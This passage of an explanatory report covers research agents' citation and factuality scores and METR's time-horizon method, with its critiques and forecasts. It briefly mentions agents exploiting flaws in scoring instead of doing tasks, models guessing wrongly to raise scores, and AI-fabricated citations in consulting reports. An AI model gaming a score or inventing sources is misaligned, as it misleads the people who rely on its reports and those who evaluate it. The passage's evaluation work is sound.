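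Good citations do not reliably go with accurate claims. Among three open agents, LangChain's had the highest citation score (15.9 out of 100) but the lowest factuality score (44.6). Smolagents' agent hardly cited anything, scoring 4.8 for citations, but had the highest factuality score (58.2). The agents run on different models, so this comparison is weak evidence on whether citing carefully helps a given agent, but a buyer cannot use one score as a substitute for the other. The factuality check can also miss errors, because a web search can turn up the same false page that misled the agent.

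### Guessing and false confidence

A report can also be more certain than its evidence allows. *DeepTRACE* included 168 questions about public debates, some of them leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted an answer as one-sided unless it included points both for and against, and counted a one-sided answer as overconfident if it was written in the most confident tone. The share of one-sided answers ranged from 55% for ChatGPT's deep research to 95% for Copilot, while at most 20% of any product's answers were overconfident. Copilot had no overconfident answers, so a cautious tone does not show that an answer is balanced. When a question was reversed, ChatGPT could give a one-sided answer in the opposite direction. An official who asks why congestion charges hurt shops may therefore get only evidence that they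 do.

Models also differ in how often they guess when they do not know a fact. Artificial Analysis measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. Its guess rate, which it calls the hallucination rate, is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it does not answer correctly:

guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions without a full answer)

Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

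A model can have both a high score and a high guess rate because the guess rate ignores its correct answers. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 12, while another answers 50 correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines 45. The first has the higher score, but its guess rate is 60%, compared with 10% for the second. About 20% of the first model's answers are false, compared with 9% of the second's. Many tests also score both a wrong answer and no answer as zero, so guessing can only raise a model's score. These rates don't apply directly to a research agent's reports, because the agent can look up what it doesn't know. They matter most when the search fails and the agent must either leave a gap or guess, as in the airport report.

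### Mistakes in published reports

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG released *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report with 45 citations. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, analyzed it and found AI-generated fabrications and garbled citations. KPMG withdrew the report, according to *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026). GPTZero benefits from publicity from such findings, but anyone can check whether a cited work exists. The news coverage came in June 2026, about eight months after the report's release.

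*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a report for a Canadian province on addressing its shortage of nurses and doctors cited nonexistent studies under the names of real researchers. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reported in August 2026 that PwC was believed to have published several AI-generated reports with invented citations and footnotes.

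These cases cannot show how often professionals publish AI errors, because they include only the errors that someone noticed. They also overrepresent citations of studies that do not exist, which are easier to expose because a title search is enough. Proving that a real 80-page evaluation does not contain a figure attributed to it requires reading the evaluation.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

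Omissions are harder to catch than false citations, which a reader can find by checking each sentence against the page it cites. If the official's report leaves out a study showing that shop sales fell, every remaining sentence can still be true and correctly cited. The official will notice the gap only if they already know about the study or search again.

A second search can help estimate how much is missing. Suppose two separate runs find 20 and 24 useful sources, with 16 in common. The second run found 80% of the first run's sources, so its 24 sources are probably about 80% of the total, which would be 30. Together the runs found 28, leaving about two undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the runs are independent. Two agents that use the same search engine will tend to miss the same pages, so the true number missing will be higher than the estimate.

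Invented content was the most common cause of bad reports for most of the five models that Xie and colleagues studied. They examined 100 reports from each model and sorted the causes of failure into missing evidence, faulty reasoning and invented content.

### Remedies with measured effects

Some fairly simple changes improve either the search or the citations. The table shows two in AI-Q and two in *DR3-Eval* with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

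| Change | Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the lead agent not to use uncited information | Sentences that their citations support | 64.5 | 69.6 |
| Give the lead agent extracts from pages instead of research notes | Sentences that their citations support | 64.5 | 69.7 |
| Search by meaning instead of matching words | Necessary sources cited | 31.3 | 49.5 |
| Allow five rounds of searching instead of one | Key points found | 32.4 | 44.6 |

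The gains in AI-Q are uncertain because Hirsch and colleagues tested both changes on 50 questions, and the standard error of each score is 3 to 4 points, almost as large as the improvement. The page extracts also raised citation precision, which falls when citations do not support their sentences, from 87.6% to 94.1%. Neither change noticeably affected the reports' quality scores.

The instruction had a clearer effect on the kinds of error that remained. Missing citations fell from 48% of the lead agent's errors to 13%, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so the share of other citation problems, such as sources that support only part of a sentence, grew. The researcher agents' share of the errors in the final reports also rose, from 15% to 23%. The instruction to the lead agent could not correct claims that were already false in the notes it received.

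## How the length of tasks an agent can complete is measured

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's ability in human working time, because a score of 16% or 82% means little outside the test that produced it. An agent's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The best agents' time horizons grew from a few minutes in 2023 to about a working week in late 2026. But nearly all of the evidence comes from software tasks, and nobody has timed a person doing most of the long ones.

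### Timing people, then testing agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method. The first version used 170 tasks that a program can score. The 66 shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files, take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Most of the others come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Seven tasks are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research.

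Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks while being timed. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For each task, METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks without timings, the researchers estimated the time.

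The human professionals often failed too. Excluding the very short tasks, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%, so an agent with a 50% success rate does about as well as they did.

Each agent then attempted every task about eight times (METR now uses six). If a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR gives similar tasks less weight so that a large family of them does not dominate the result.

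The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as lengthening it from 10 hours to 20.

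### A worked example with GPT-5

In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures determine the curve relating success rate to task length.

The 50% figure gives *h* = 137 minutes. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so *β*(log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Since 137 minutes is 2.45 doublings of 25 minutes, *β* is 1.386 / 2.45, or about 0.565. A one-hour task is 1.19 doublings below the horizon, so its predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.565 × 1.19)), or about 66%.

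The table applies the same calculation to other task lengths. For comparison, the last column shows the results if every minute of human work carried the same risk of failure.

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted success | Success if every minute were equally risky |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% | 30% |
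| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

GPT-5 should thus complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, although its horizon is just over two hours. It should also fail a third of one-hour tasks. Its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer than it would if the risk of failure per minute were constant, probably because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning an agent on a task it has failed may therefore help little.

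Many users need more than 80% reliability. Extending GPT-5's curve gives a 99% time horizon of about 29 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. A reliable estimate would require many more very short tasks, almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and, as METR (2026) points out, the method would give every model a 99% time horizon of zero.

### What a time horizon does not measure

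A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI can do. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messier, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of scored by a program.

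The horizon is also based on how long tasks take people who are new to them, much like a freelancer or a new employee. On a small set of changes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If the same ratio held for all the tasks, GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes would be only 8 to 27 minutes of a maintainer's time. An adviser who has worked on congestion charges for years is like the maintainer, so the horizon overstates how much of the adviser's time an agent could replace.

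METR also doesn't count a collection of independent pieces of work as one long task. By its definition, solving 1,000 one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This excludes much of what makes research slow for people. The official's two days of collecting traffic counts from 30 websites, for example, would count as 30 short tasks. An agent can therefore do days of a person's work in minutes without having a time horizon of days.

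### How the estimates changed

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, starting from two seconds for GPT-2. They estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at nearly the same rate.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows five of them.

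| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks (minutes) | 50% horizon, new tasks (minutes) | 95% interval, new tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model was the same. Most of the changes came from the new tasks and from chance variation between runs. Horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the estimated trend steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

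The new set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31, and the other times were estimates. The horizons of the strongest models therefore depend largely on those estimates. Many of the vendors' claims about hours saved have the same weakness.

The strongest models also began to complete almost all of the tasks. The horizon is the task length at which the success curve falls to 50%, and an agent that rarely fails gives little evidence of where that point is. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current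 tasks.

The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But an error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking people's failed attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the trend, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

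A more basic objection is that the method may produce the exponential trend by itself. The forum user shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost automatically continue the trend. METR also mostly adds models that it expects to do better than earlier ones, and developers try to improve on this kind of task. These last two points are good reasons not to treat the trend as a measure of AI progress in general. The argument about the logistic curve is weaker. The curve determines how a success rate translates into hours, but the models' release dates play no part in fitting it, so horizons would have stopped growing if models had stopped improving in 2024.

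### The November 2026 update

METR published its next set of measurements on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that they estimated would take people much longer than the original ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

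The update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. That is shorter than the seven months in the original paper and slightly shorter than the roughly four months in *Time Horizon 1.1*. A doubling time of 3.6 months means that horizons grow about 10-fold in a year, but the interval is wide enough to include growth from about 5-fold to about 50-fold.

The update also tested work that depends on judgment, where models did worse than people. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

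Training is one likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks, whose success can be checked quickly and clearly. A program can test whether code runs, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often been skeptical of claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

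A research report requires both looking up facts, such as London's traffic figure, and making judgments, such as whether that figure is comparable with Stockholm's. A week-long horizon on software tasks is better evidence about an agent's ability to look up facts than about its judgment.

### Are equal steps equally hard?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible one:

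log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* *f*(log₂ *t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, *α* is the model's ability, and *f* converts the time a task takes a human into difficulty. All models share the same *f*, which can rise or stay level but not fall. Where *f* is steeper, added task length increases the difficulty for AI more.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. This means a task that takes a person 25 minutes is on average about as hard for a model as one that takes 5. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

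To test whether the flexible curve was an improvement, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results for the rest. It did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. The two nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction changes earlier estimates more than recent ones.

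They also plotted each model's ability *α* without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these values almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, even more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability on software tasks even where its minutes and hours are misleading. A model that moves up the chart has improved, but the length of tasks it can do may not have grown by the factor shown.

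The re-analysis also supports the pattern in GPT-5's results. When a model attempted the same task several times, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent and had the success rates that the standard curve predicts, the figure would be only about 60%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on aspects of the task other than how long it takes a human.

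Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they warned that beyond the longest tasks, which take about 30 hours, the curve relating time to difficulty could again be flat or steep. This uncertainty affects any forecast based on the trend.

### Time horizons outside software

METR has applied the method to other fields, mostly by reusing published test results. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adjusts for correct guesses on multiple-choice questions and uses a different method for Tesla's self-driving data. Horizons also grew exponentially in other fields, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model might manage hours of work in one field and only minutes or seconds in another.

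In some fields, how long a task takes a person barely predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR found this for questions about videos. A time horizon is not very meaningful there, because models are not much more likely to fail the tasks that take people longer.

The broadest evidence on office work comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT's FutureTech group. It covers more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. Experienced workers evaluated the models' output more than 60,000 times. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

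Over the same period, models started much lower on software tasks than on office tasks but improved faster. GPT-4o, released in the second quarter of 2024, had a horizon of about 9 minutes on METR's original tasks, and GPT-5, released in the third quarter of 2025, had a horizon of 137 minutes. If GPT-5's slope is used for both models, the formula gives a success rate on 90-minute tasks of 13% for GPT-4o and 58% for GPT-5. Part of the difference between software and office tasks may be due to the standard, since the MIT study's forecasts are for work of minimally sufficient quality, which is probably easier to achieve than passing a program's tests.

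Nguyen and Fithian note that human time was also a weak predictor of success in the MIT study. This makes a time horizon for office work very sensitive to small changes in success rate. Suppose each doubling of human time lowered the logarithm of the odds of success by only 0.1, compared with 0.565 for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. A model with 60% success on 90-minute tasks would then have a 50% time horizon of about 25 hours. If its success rate rose by ten percentage points to 70%, the horizon would grow 21-fold to about 530 hours, or three months of full-time work.

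Agents may also have much shorter horizons on real work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates for models of the same ability. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. By those ratios, an eight-hour horizon on METR's scale would correspond to 12 to 15 minutes of the companies' own work. The exact ratios are doubtful because the METR-style figures were converted from scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, not measured directly. But shorter horizons on company work are consistent with METR's finding that models do worse on messier tasks.

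Neither METR nor the MIT study by Mertens and colleagues gives a separate time horizon for research reports with citations. The closest example in METR's original paper is looking up simple facts on Wikipedia, which takes a person about a minute. The MIT study's text-based tasks are more like report-writing, but its headline results combine many kinds of office work.

OpenAI's GDPval, whose tasks take seven hours on average, is a rough substitute. GPT-5.2's 70.9% would suggest a 50% time horizon of more than seven hours for well-specified documents, longer than the five hours or so that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 on software. But beating one professional's document is a different standard from passing a program's test, and an average over tasks of all lengths does not show how quickly success falls as reports get longer. To measure that, researchers would have to time people writing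 reports of different lengths and agree on what counts as a pass. Agreeing on a pass may be harder, since experts often disagree about which of two reports is better.

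## How far the trend in task length can be extended

If the best agents' time horizon is about 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 200 hours, or five working weeks, around the end of July 2027. The doubling time comes from METR's November update. The 40 hours is a round number based on reports that the strongest models in that update can complete about a working week of human work. METR measured the trend on software tasks, so the projection is useful for other work only if progress on that work is similar.

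### The arithmetic

A horizon that starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* months reaches *h* after

*t* = *d* × log₂(*h* / *h*₀)

months. Going from 40 to 200 hours takes 2.32 doublings, or 8.4 months at 3.6 months each. The table counts from 20 November 2026 and adds a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

| Doubling time | 200 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months (low end of METR's interval) | April 2027 | November 2027 |
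| 3.6 months (METR's estimate) | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 4.9 months (high end of the interval) | November 2027 | March 2029 |
| 7 months (METR's original trend) | March 2028 | March 2030 |

The dates also depend on the starting value. Those in the second row would be 3.6 months later if the true horizon in November was 20 hours, and 3.6 months earlier if it was 80 hours. An error of that size is plausible, since Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their update that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

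### Reasons to expect more growth

The simplest argument for extending the trend is its record so far. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019. Reaching a working week took about 16 doublings, and reaching 200 hours would take only 2.3 more. Growth has also sped up. METR (2026) puts the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at 196 days. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. The latest estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

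METR compared several curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It has seen no sign of a slowdown since. But an S-shaped curve also looks exponential until it starts to level off. METR points out that when such a curve is fitted only to early data, small changes in that data can produce wildly different ceilings. The data therefore support projecting two or three more doublings much better than projecting ten.

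Forecasters have also underestimated the trend. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the January forecasts much too conservative and raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

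METR's November result of about 40 hours is well above the first guess and well below the second, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. Greenblatt had earlier seen reasonably good arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes that month. Experts have therefore guessed both too high and too low. Simple extrapolation did better in 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late 2025, and doubling that every four months gives 40 hours a year later. But four months was not an obvious choice at the time, and the seven-month trend would have given about 16 hours.

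AI companies are also still adding computing power and researchers, and their agents now do some of the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's assessment of Anthropic to argue that this help is already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They work at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They now expect that by the end of 2027 AI could replace all of a company's human researchers, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

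The evidence for this speed-up is still limited. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

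Even if the speed-up from agents' help is real, the current trend may already include it. Dividing the old doubling time of seven months by 1.9 gives 3.7 months, almost exactly the current one. In that case, the doubling time would shorten further only if the agents' help kept growing. That help cannot explain the whole change, because growth had already become faster in 2024, when GPT-4o had a horizon of about 9 minutes on METR's tasks and could hardly have done much research. Reinforcement learning probably explains some of that earlier acceleration. If companies were then catching up on a neglected method, part of the gain cannot happen again.

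### Objections to the tasks and the timings

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results are too flawed to support any conclusion about the future. He first points out that on the messier half of METR's original tasks, which is closer to real work, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Public solutions also exist for about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the main source of METR's tasks, so models may have seen the answers in training.

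Witkin also notes that METR timed only about three successful attempts per task, by people recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and only the fastest person on a task received the bonus for speed. An average participant could therefore earn more by working slowly.

Inflated timings would not affect the doubling time if they raised every horizon by the same factor, but Witkin argues that the inflation may differ between short and long tasks. Suppose, for example, that an expert needs half the measured time on a 10-minute task but a tenth of it on an eight-hour task. Progress from 10 minutes to eight hours, or 5.6 doublings, then becomes progress from 5 minutes to 48 minutes, or 3.3 doublings, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 12 months.

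But one of Witkin's examples suggests a bias in the opposite direction. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's participants spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates the measured length of short tasks more than long ones, so removing it would make growth look faster. ErnestScribbler's recalculation could not settle whether there is a bias that grows with task length. Witkin gives good reasons to distrust any exact number of hours, but they do not justify discarding the trend.

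A more specific weakness is that few tasks are close to the horizon at any given time. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original set had only six tasks that take people two to four hours, and most were cybersecurity contests. Training a model on such contests could lengthen its horizon without improving it much at anything else. The same problem now affects longer tasks.

### Do very long tasks exist?

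Cotra also questions whether a horizon of several weeks means much. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging task among five people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project that takes several person-years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. Cotra describes most such software projects as collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

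If that is right, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, and others would do it. The measured horizon could then grow much faster than the current trend. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could do without that understanding might take two months.

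This is harder to settle because METR doesn't count a collection of independent tasks as one long task, so the more easily long work divides, the fewer 200-hour tasks there are to test. Cotra's colleague Tom has suggested measuring how many days a large team would need instead of how many hours one person would need. The two measures could differ enormously for work that divides well.

### Training, cost and the scale itself

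The growth may also be limited to work whose results are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, which mostly concern programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on these two fields in training, and results in both can be verified. Epoch found no similar acceleration on a machine-learning test in which the models had no outside tools, though a year of earlier data was too little to rule one out. METR's results on tasks that require judgment, which Newsroom America reported, also suggest that the growth is limited in this way.

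Cost could slow the trend even if the methods keep working. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. For researchers at the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000, more than double September's. These totals reflect heavier use and more expensive models, so they do not show how much one task costs. But if spending kept growing 62% a month, it would be more than 300 times as high after a year. If agents need more computing per attempt to complete longer tasks, task length will grow more slowly once budgets grow more slowly.

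Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to the vertical axis of METR's chart. Saying that AI is improving exponentially requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI. A student who scores 6 out of 10 on a math test is probably better at math than one who scores 4, but not 50% better.

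Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5.3 hours on METR's measure, and Opus 4.6 about 12. If these hours measured capability directly, the step between these two consecutive models would, oddly, be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On Epoch's index of benchmarks, by contrast, progress looks like a fairly steady straight line. Lewis considers the two charts essentially the same picture with different vertical axes.

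This is a strong objection to the claim that AI is getting exponentially smarter. It matters less for predicting when agents will complete 200-hour tasks, because the meaning of an hour of human work doesn't depend on what intelligence is. The projection still requires each future doubling of task length to add about as much difficulty as past doublings did. Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings between 2 and 30 minutes did not add about equal difficulty, and nobody has enough data to test this beyond 30 hours.

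### Reliable success comes later

All of these dates are for 50% success, which few employers would accept from a person. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, has proposed a simple model of how success falls with task length. It assumes that an agent runs a constant risk of a fatal mistake for every minute the task would take a person. With a 50% horizon of *h*, the probability of completing a task of length *t* is

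*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*, *t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*), where *h* is the horizon at 50%. The horizon is 0.32 *h* at 80% and *h*/69 at 99%. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with *h* as the half-life.

Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, based on its 50% horizon of 137 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, according to tdo. The table compares the model with METR's logistic curve, first for GPT-5 and then for a future agent with a 50% horizon of 200 hours.

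| Success rate | GPT-5, Ord's model | GPT-5, METR's curve | Future agent, Ord's model | Future agent, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 64 hours | 36 hours |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes | 30 hours | 14 hours |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds | 2.9 hours | 43 minutes |

Ord's model overestimates GPT-5's success rate on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. This would be expected if the risk of failure is constant within each kind of task but differs between kinds. For example, if GPT-5 had a half-life of 35 minutes on half of the tasks and 24 hours on the rest, its average success rate would be 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 137 minutes, which matches both of METR's figures. At 137 minutes, it would succeed on 7% of attempts at the hard kind and 94% at the easy kind. That fits METR's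 finding that GPT-5 either always solved or always failed most tasks of about this length.

So the model may still be useful to an employer who repeatedly delegates the same kind of work. After enough attempts, the employer can estimate the half-life for that work and use it to decide how long a task to delegate.

On either curve, agents reach a 99% success rate on tasks of a given length much later than they reach 50%. METR expects similar trends at all success rates. If horizons double every 3.6 months at all of them, the lag is 22 months in Ord's model and 29 months on METR's curve.

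### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers work that the company's researchers delegated to agents. It estimates how long each task would have taken a person and how often agents completed it without anyone stepping in. The first two rows of the table show these estimates. The last two come from a rough calculation that fits METR's curve to the estimates, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

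| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of five months, which is not far from METR's trend. But it is only about one-eighteenth of the 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly grew, but that result is fragile because it depends on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups, and a change of a few points in one success rate would change it a lot.

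The kind of work mattered more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. This gap was 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two length groups in October. Part of the gap may reflect length, if watching a training run takes a person less time than writing the code.

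Naam uses these figures and those in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart are badly misleading. He estimates that the strongest model available on 1 September had a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times his estimate for work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). His ratios for models of equal ability, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, are a fairer comparison. For the *AI 2027* forecast, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. He attributes the gap to benchmark tasks being more clear-cut than work inside a company.

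Naam acknowledges that Epoch's index may not be the ideal way to estimate a METR-style horizon, but a rough check supports his conversion. Ratios of 33 and 41 imply METR-style horizons of about 6 to 7 hours at 80% success. METR's own 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours. The two results are too close for a faulty conversion to explain a 30-fold gap.

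Anthropic may also be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That would weaken the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with work inside two particular companies, but not the ratios for models of equal ability. Naam could not test Anthropic in the same way because it has not released comparable data, which he criticizes. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic has reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. This share of work cannot be converted into a success rate for tasks of a given length.

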